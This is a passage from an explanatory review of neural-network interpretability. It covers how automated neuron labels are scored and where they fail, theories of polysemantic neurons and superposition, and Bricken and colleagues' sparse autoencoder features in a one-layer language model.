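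Another remedy is to write several labels per neuron, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one method, which samples passages from the top 1% of activations, sorts them by similarity into five groups, and describes each group separately. This should help with a neuron that responds strongly to two unrelated things, but not with weak responses, because the explainer receives only passages from the top 1%. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to label such neurons, and the interpretability company Goodfire also uses agents to write descriptions.

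### The label depends on the text

A label can also be wrong because the passages came from only one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, noticed this in BERT, a Google model from 2018 that represents text instead of continuing it. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated it were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone using only one of these sources would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

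To find out how common this is, they passed about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT. Annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or top examples.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of cases | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
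| At random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Annotators found fewer patterns in random sets of sentences, so they weren't simply imagining them. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns mainly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection fills its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other, even if the direction has no particular meaning.

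The "neurons" here are the 768 entries of BERT's final vector for a marker token at the start of each sentence, not MLP neurons. The architecture doesn't single out those entries, so it isn't surprising that random directions did equally well. Random directions might not do as well as MLP neurons. The dependence on the text is more worrying, because it isn't specific to these units.

Some meanings did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce. They advise testing every label on several collections. Choi and colleagues partly did this by drawing equally on web pages and chatbot conversations.

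### High scores, wrong labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring of Bills and colleagues' labels. They counted roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them in sentences. To measure specificity, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

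Sensitivity was 64% and specificity 50%. Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall, in that order, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

They counted any activation above zero as active. This is a strict test of specificity, because Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. But it makes sensitivity as high as possible, and the neurons were still inactive on more than a third of the examples that their labels covered.

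These labels scored so well because Bills and colleagues used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score drops only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

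In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that the problem is general. In their hypothetical example, a neuron that is active on pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column gives the number of pictures where the label applies and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
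|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Judging whether a neuron's label should be "pet" takes both specificity and sensitivity, because specificity alone can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and sensitivity alone can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". People who only check whether a label fits the top examples are measuring just specificity, so they will tend to accept labels that are too broad.

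Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of 18 scoring methods. They took correct labels for units in vision and language models, then either removed half of the cases each label covered or added as many wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five methods passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and the overlap measure. Adding wrong cases lowered the correlation for 99.9% of units when it was calculated over randomly chosen inputs, but for only 60% when it was calculated over a mixture of top and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues did.

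Choi and colleagues' scores have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because four-fifths of their passages are top examples. Using purely random passages would avoid it, but scoring a neuron that is active on one passage in 10,000 would then require a very large number of passages.

The choice of scoring method can also change the verdict on a whole set of neurons. *DUNE* (2026) scored neurons from one layer of a small Gemma model in four automated ways, and the averages were 71.7, 63.4, 20.5 and, for simulation, 2.0. The scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the first alone would give a very different impression from the last. Good scores also don't guarantee that a model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied learned features instead of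 neurons, and found that in many settings the scores were much the same for trained models as for models with random weights.

### Do the labelled neurons do anything?

Huang and colleagues also tested causal effects by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They set up similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together account for 27% of all the labels.

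They found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer as predicted. This is only weak evidence against the labels, since many neurons may jointly produce an answer. The stronger evidence is that swapping the group of neurons with the best labels for a concept usually did no better than swapping the same number of random neurons, with numbers as the only exception. Swapping neurons chosen without labels, because their activations tracked the relevant words, did far better. So some neurons did affect these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

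This is less surprising because the explainer was shown only the text that activates a neuron, with no information about what the neuron then does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires evidence of both what activates a neuron and what it does before matching it to a concept.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, labelled units by their effect on the model's output. One method finds the logits that the unit's output vector raises and lowers most, and gives the explainer the top 50 tokens and the bottom 50. The other artificially raises the unit's activation on 32 short passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most. This evidence can complement the text that activates a unit. For example, one unit is active mainly on text about business and competition, and its output promotes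 the idea of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

They tested the labels against both inputs and outputs, on learned features and on 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For inputs, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. Choi and colleagues' labels passed for 89.8% of the neurons, compared with 71% to 74% for labels based on outputs alone. The test is easy to pass, because a label unrelated to the neuron would pass about half the time, and "cats" would pass for a neuron that responds to all animals.

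In the harder output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised a unit's activation while the model generated text, did the same with two random units, and asked another model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Labels based on outputs generally beat labels based on top examples, and combining the two usually worked best. But even the better results for units in MLP layers were only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Poor labels may not fully explain the low scores, because one MLP unit changes the stream only slightly and its effect on the text can be hard to see.

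Labels based on outputs also have weaknesses. They work less well in early layers and can describe only what the vocabulary can express. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) deals with this by treating the activating text as the main evidence and using promoted tokens only when they form a clear pattern. When they do, it uses the narrower reading, so a unit that is active on the names of many cities but promotes only one gets that city as its label.

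## Why do many neurons respond to unrelated things?

A short label suits a neuron that responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known example from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

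Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to things that seem unrelated. The cause matters to anyone who wants to match neurons to behaviours. If the inputs share something that people have overlooked, a better label would solve the problem, but if the mixture is arbitrary, no label will fit and the neuron is the wrong thing to study.

### More features than neurons

The usual answer since 2022 has been superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks that squeeze a list of numbers through a narrower layer and then try to rebuild the list. Each number stands for one feature, such as how much a passage is about chess, and is usually zero. Two formulas describe the whole network:

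h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h holds the activations of the narrow layer, and y is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and Wᵀh lists the dot products of h with those directions. Training sets W and the constants b.

Suppose there are three features and only two neurons. Three directions on a flat surface can't all be at right angles to each other, so some have to overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the dot product of any two is then −0.5. With b at zero, the network does this:

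| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 for the other two. ReLU turns these into zeros, so the reconstruction is perfect. When two equally strong features are active, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out completely. When strengths differ, weaker features lose the most. If feature 1 has a strength of 1 and feature 2 has a strength of 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and 0.

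Anyone who studied these neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. The first neuron's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, and the second's rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3.

The arrangement helps only if features are rare. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. Without sharing, the network can give two features a neuron each and always report the third as zero, for an average squared error of p. With sharing, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 1%, the error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.01 without, about 66 times as large. At p = 50%, sharing is slightly worse (0.56 against 0.50). Most of the names, places and technical terms a language model handles are much rarer than 1%, so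 it is reasonable to expect superposition in language models.

Packing in more features can also weaken the true readings. Elhage and colleagues also tried five features in two dimensions. If these form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31, and ReLU doesn't remove a positive false reading. Setting b to −0.31 does, but it also cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this as a general drawback of nonlinear read-outs, which suppress small interference by shrinking the real values as well. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, depending on the data and the width of the layer, the best solution can instead be to represent some of the extra features and drop the rest.

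*Toy Models of Superposition* itself says it is very unclear how much of this applies to real models. The toy network applies ReLU only at the read-out, not in its narrow layer, so that layer is more like the residual stream than an MLP layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition should occur in the stream, with little or none among the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression far more. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, hundreds of thousands of neurons all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

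Theory partly supports this. The 2026 review cites a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, computing the answers takes more network width than storing them in a layer. But computing with overlapping features is possible. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* trained a small network to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. Some of its neurons used the overlapping scheme that theory predicted, and others used a strategy without superposition.

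### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible because it requires combinations of neurons. Individual neurons still responded to several features.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. The table gives the average loss for two ways of using the neuron, with the squared error for comparison.

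| The neuron fires on | Probability of the correct token | Average loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 after A, 1/3 after B, C or D | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1/2 in every case | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

The neuron that fires on both A and B gives the lower loss, so training favours it, even though A and B have nothing in common. With either neuron, the correct token gets a probability of 50% on average, but the loss uses a logarithm, which penalises low probabilities heavily. Under squared error, the two neurons would do equally well in this example, and Bricken and colleagues note that models trained on squared error may do equally well with monosemantic neurons. But language models aren't trained on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic.

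That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. It depends on the four features being equally common. If A occurs half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, firing on A alone gives a loss of 0.55 and firing on A and B gives 0.61, so responding only to a common feature can give a lower loss. The conclusion also depends on a single neuron having to carry all the information. In an ordinary transformer, many neurons are active on each token, and a second neuron can distinguish A from B. The experiment with one active neuron at a time shows that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this pressure matters in ordinary models.

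### An attempt to build cleaner neurons

A milder change to the architecture had already worked better, with a catch. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of the layer's total after exponentiation:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

This mostly preserves large values and shrinks small ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which should make training more likely to represent it with a single neuron.

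To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons, half from SoLU models and half from ordinary ones, without knowing which was which. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the proportion of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it raised the proportion only from 33% to 42%. One possible reason is that a larger model's neurons stand for subtler things that an evaluator can't recognise in two minutes.

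With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a rescaling step, LayerNorm, after SoLU removed this loss in performance. But LayerNorm enlarges any vector that is small overall, so it can restore the spread-out features that SoLU had suppressed. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU moved some features onto single neurons and left the rest in small activations, where they are harder to find than before. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure too, because it used only strong activations, which are an especially poor guide in a model that pushes strong activations towards single concepts.

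"Softmax Linear Units" treats its results as moderate evidence for superposition, because discouraging superposition harmed the model. But the harm could have another cause. Four neurons that each have an activation of 1 could represent one feature spread across them, or four separate features with one neuron each. SoLU shrinks the activations equally in both cases, so a network with no superposition would also perform worse if it relied on several weak signals at once.

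### Neurons that spread into neighbouring concepts

In work published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most of the mixtures develop step by step during training rather than arbitrarily. A neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to something close to it, then to something close to that. He calls this recursive generalization. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

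The one-neuron example suggests why this might happen. Suppose A and B are followed by the same token. If the neuron fires on both, the loss is 0.35, because the model predicts the next token with certainty when the neuron is on and has only C and D to choose between when it's off. If the neuron fires on A and C instead, the loss is still 0.69. Training pushes the neuron to cover more than one feature in either case, but adding a related feature lowers the loss much more than adding an unrelated one. "Diy" and "do it yourself" are followed by many of the same words, so one output vector works for both.

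Cammarata also thinks the field misread its best-known evidence, some of which he helped produce. In 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* considered whether a cat's paw and the front of a car might share some deep feature, but judged it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things. Cammarata now says that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), flames, the jets of water from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes also activate it, while round shapes lower its activation. Earlier researchers had studied such neurons by using an algorithm to adjust an image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images regardless of what the neuron detected.

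The other famous case is a circuit that Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as though the network were storing "car" in a combination of them. This was the original example of superposition, and Cammarata says it is the only such circuit anyone has published. If it were superposition, later neurons would have to recover "car" from that combination, and he reports that none do. As 高 describes the new analysis, the "dog" neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera. A car seen from the front fits that description, and the signal passes on to the neurons for both cars and dogs.

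### What the retrained vision model shows

The retraining experiments are stronger evidence than a new reading of two old cases, which could be mistaken. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with some ordinary architectural improvements from later years. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. The improved model stayed interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

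Better tools can't explain the whole improvement, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. More neurons can't explain it either, because the number of neurons didn't increase. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make InceptionV1 hard to read, but it doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the improved network. Changes that help deep layers learn, such as adding a residual stream, can also give a network another place to keep overlapping features.

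In a harsher test, which 高 describes, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features to share them, these 10 should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to clear but broad categories. One responded to curves and loops in general, which had previously taken ten detectors for curves at different angles. The result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because the theory would predict little sharing between unrelated features in that layer. Sharing helps only when features are rare, and curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph.

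*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier paper on the same network, split some of its polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts using sparse autoencoders, which learn features spread over many neurons. This seems to suggest that the original mixtures were arbitrary, but a successful split doesn't show that. It may be possible to split a V-shape neuron into "cat" and "car" parts even if the network doesn't treat them separately.

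For language models, the vision results mainly remove a reason to believe in superposition. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into a thousand categories, whereas a language model must handle a vast number of rare names and facts, for which the numerical argument for superposition is strongest. Cammarata's case about language models rests on separate evidence, including his estimate for the poles of a Qwen model. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That seems too harsh for the retraining experiments, but fairer for the extension to language models, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis.

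A weakness of recursive generalization is that it can explain almost anything after the fact. 高 illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. With that many steps available, a researcher could connect citations to Korean text. The explanation becomes testable only when someone follows a neuron through training and checks that the steps happened in that order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way.

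### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations do make different predictions about a neuron that responds to two things, A and B.

| Test | Superposition | Sharing that lowers the loss | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is present | other neurons cancel the neuron's push towards B | B's tokens gain probability too | the neuron's output suits A and B alike |
| A and B are both present | the model handles each less well | no special difficulty | no special difficulty |
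| Save copies of the model during training | B can appear at any point | B can appear at any point | B appears after something that links it to A |
| Retrain from another random start | A pairs with something different | A pairs with something different, unless A and B predict similar tokens | A pairs with something related |
| Retrain with fewer neurons | more unrelated things per neuron | more things per neuron, related or not | broader versions of the same concepts |

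Elhage and colleagues saw several neurons in small SoLU language models "split" in larger ones. Where a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal digits in general, a larger one had separate neurons for particular digits, such as 3. This resembles the coarse and fine car neurons in the retrained InceptionV1. But Elhage and colleagues noticed these cases informally and didn't count how often unrelated meanings separated into different neurons instead.

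The test with different random starts is harder to interpret. Few of GPT-2's neurons had close counterparts in the retrained copies that Gurnee and colleagues compared, which is roughly what we would expect if the groupings were arbitrary. But two networks could also group the same things in different sensible ways, as two libraries can shelve the same books differently. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the things that share a neuron are related in every copy, even when the groupings differ.

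All of these tests require a decision about what counts as one thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers use several criteria, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and that a neuron can meet one and fail another. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found fails the first because its inputs are unrelated, but it has the same output for both, so other neurons have no wrong meaning to cancel. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Finding that a neuron promotes Korean characters during English dialogue, and that other neurons cancel them, would be much stronger evidence of superposition than a list of the texts that activate the neuron.

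## What did Bricken et al. find?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a small language model in which one neuron responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They argued that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior", in the words of Anthropic's short summary of the work, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. People sometimes cite their paper as evidence for nearly the opposite claim, that single neurons correspond to particular behaviours. The units that did match something recognisable were features, which are directions in the space of neuron activations, usually spread over many neurons.

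The model was also tiny, with one attention block and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, while Qwen3-8B has more than 800 times as many neurons. The small model's neurons used ReLU, so their activations were never negative and each neuron had only one pole. A model like this can't hold a conversation, and "behaviour" here means which token it predicts next, such as more Arabic letters after Arabic letters. The paper doesn't test for flattery, deception or any other lasting tendency.

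Having only one layer makes the evidence easier to interpret, though. After the MLP layer, the model only converts the residual stream to logits, so a feature's effect on each logit is roughly proportional to its activation. In a deeper model, later layers could transform the feature's effect in almost any way.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take the layer's 512 activations on one token as a vector x. Bricken and colleagues wanted to write x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

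x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, a vector of 512 numbers scaled to length 1. Each f is that feature's activation on this token, and b is a constant vector. Only the activations change with the text. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary. The dictionaries in this study had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and most of the results come from one with 4,096, or eight features per neuron.

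Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is normally impossible, because many combinations of features add up to the same x. It becomes possible if nearly all the features are at zero on any given token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to find solutions of this kind. Its first half, the encoder, computes the activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of 512 weights for feature i, and cᵢ is a constant. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x using the first formula. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average over tokens:

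squared distance between x and the rebuilt x + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 term, penalizes feature activation, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly by giving each neuron its own feature, and we would learn nothing from the features.

The imaginary Arabic example from earlier shows what the penalty does. Suppose "Arabic" corresponds to 0.6 of neuron 1 plus 0.8 of neuron 2, and an Arabic passage produces activations of 3 and 4. A dictionary with one feature per neuron rebuilds these with feature activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs a single activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second dictionary has the lower loss and training moves towards it. But if neuron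 1 usually acts alone, a feature for that neuron by itself gives the lowest penalty, so the method can also return single neurons.

The same arithmetic can also mislead. Suppose neuron 1 detects Arabic script and neuron 2 independently detects religious writing. When both are active, a combined "Arabic religious writing" feature again has a penalty of 5λ instead of 7λ. A dictionary with spare capacity may well include this feature, even if the network treats script and subject separately.

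Bricken and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors, one per token, and found that more data made the features look sharper. They chose a simple method partly because a more powerful one might have found features in the activations that the model itself could not extract. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer. The training used no information about the model's predictions, so they could use a feature's effect on those predictions as a separate check.

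### The Arabic feature

The feature that Bricken et al. study in most detail activates on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. To decide whether a token counts as Arabic script, they wrote an automatic test based on the ranges of character codes assigned to each script. The test compares the text's probability in Arabic script with its probability in the training data as a whole.

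Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times the base rate. The share is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, but three out of four of the weakest activations are on tokens that the test doesn't classify as Arabic.

Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives three possible reasons for the weak activations. The test may miss some Arabic text because it doesn't count the spaces, line breaks and punctuation inside it. The model may not identify scripts reliably, which is plausible for such a weak model. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that features missing from it appear as weak activations of the features it contains. The last would be the most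 worrying, because it would make the feature slightly polysemantic. The study doesn't establish which explanation is correct, but weak activations have little effect on this model's predictions.

The feature is less sensitive than it is specific. It does not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where a different Arabic feature is active. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the feature usually activates only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the result of the script test. For two rare yes-or-no signals, the correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough guide, because the feature's activation is a matter of degree.

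Bricken and colleagues then looked at what the feature does:

- They calculated how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. Most tokens were close to zero, and a small separate group with much higher values consisted of Arabic characters and fragments of them.
- They ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution from the neurons' activations and letting the model continue. In an Arabic passage, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that came next and a higher one to the full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts.
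- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at the highest value they had ever observed. The model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

There is some evidence of all five kinds for this feature, unlike any of the neurons compared earlier. The evidence that the feature is necessary is the weakest. Ablating it makes Arabic tokens less likely, but several other features also respond to Arabic script, so the model might well still write Arabic without it.

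To see whether the Arabic feature could also be found by looking at neurons, Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with any Arabic among their 20 most activating passages. They found one, and only one of its 20 passages was in Arabic. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are all negative. A ReLU neuron's activation can't go below zero, so a negative weight means the neuron is less active than the other features alone would make it. The largest effects of Arabic on single neurons are therefore reductions in activity, which nobody would notice by reading a neuron's most activating passages.

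The neuron whose activity best tracks the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English, of which Arabic is only a small part. The tokens it promotes include Russian and Korean ones. Bricken and colleagues point out that it could be reasonable for a network to use one neuron for several languages, since a passage is seldom in both Arabic and Korean.

Bricken et al. repeated the whole procedure on a second model that differed only in its random starting weights. The second model had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original feature, and both features strongly promote Arabic characters. Their effects on logits had a correlation of only 0.23, mostly because the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary dominate the correlation, and the effects on those tokens are small and differ haphazardly between the models.

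### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken et al. ran the same checks on three other features. One responds to DNA sequences, written as long strings of A, C, G and T. Another responds to base64, which writes data as letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. The third responds to Hebrew script.

| Feature | Correlation with an automatic test | What else activates the most similar neuron | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
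|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.74 | other non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | almost entirely other things | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | other non-English languages | 0.92 |

The low figure for base64 is probably due more to the test than to the feature, because the test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and have a feature of their own. The DNA test wrongly rejects sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", and in nearly all the examples where the test and the feature disagreed, the text was DNA.

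The model also had more than one base64 feature. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on single digits. They promoted similar tokens, except that the digit feature gave other digits a much lower logit, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token and so a digit standing alone is never followed by another. A third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The model had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, which the researchers had not been looking for.

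Bricken and colleagues chose these four cases because a short program can recognise each context, so the cases are not a random sample. Text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder for a short program to recognise.

Bricken et al. also describe longer patterns that arise when features act in turn. The base64 feature promotes tokens such as "Qg", which activate the feature again once the model writes them. Names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two features. One responds to words in capitals and promotes an underscore, and the other responds to underscores and promotes another word in capitals. With a larger dictionary, a chain of features reproduced a stock phrase from software licences. This is the nearest the study comes to behaviour that lasts longer than a token. But each feature still affects only the next token, and the features act in sequence because the training text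 has that order, not because the model learned them as a group.

### How typical are the good cases?

To judge the other features, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens that unit promoted. The text examples came from 11 levels of activation, from barely active to the maximum.

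The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn couldn't even think of a hypothesis. It is hard to explain a gap that size by bad luck, but the test had weaknesses:

- There was one annotator, who was also an author.
- Jermyn scored 412 activation levels across 162 features and neurons, or about 2.5 per unit, so a second meaning could easily have gone unseen.
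- The blinding may have been imperfect, because neurons are active far more often than features. On random text, the average neuron was at zero 54% of the time and the average feature 88% of the time.
- The sample left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were active on fewer than one token in a million or on none at all.

Features also scored better than neurons when Claude described the units and predicted their activations, much as GPT-4 had done for Bills and colleagues. In another test, Claude used only the description to decide whether a unit would promote a given token. The unit strongly promoted half the tokens, and the rest were random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. These results support the human scores, though Claude was still wrong about a quarter of the time for features, and its above-chance accuracy for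 neurons shows that their descriptions carried some information.

The activation test used many passages on which the unit was known to be active, although such passages are very rare in ordinary text. In the appendix, Bricken and colleagues weighted each passage by how common it really is. Many features' scores then dropped close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to features being almost always off, so that a description even slightly too broad does badly. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and its description wrongly covers one token in 1,000, about ten out of every eleven predictions of activity are wrong. The explanation is reasonable, but a description good enough to recognise a feature's typical examples can still be nearly useless for finding them in ordinary text.

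Features also recurred more reliably across the two models than neurons did. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of that difference may be because each feature had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had 512.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model, in a replication summarised alongside the paper. A large share of the features were again interpretable. Only 4% closely matched a single neuron, another 4% needed between two and ten, and the other 92% were spread over many. Since the autoencoder could have returned single neurons, this is fairly strong evidence against neurons as the units of this kind of model. However, more than half of Nanda's features were hardly ever active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which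 Nanda couldn't interpret. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar group, which they took to be a side effect of training the autoencoder. Nanda doubted this because the same direction appeared with different random starting points.

### How much of the layer do the features account for?

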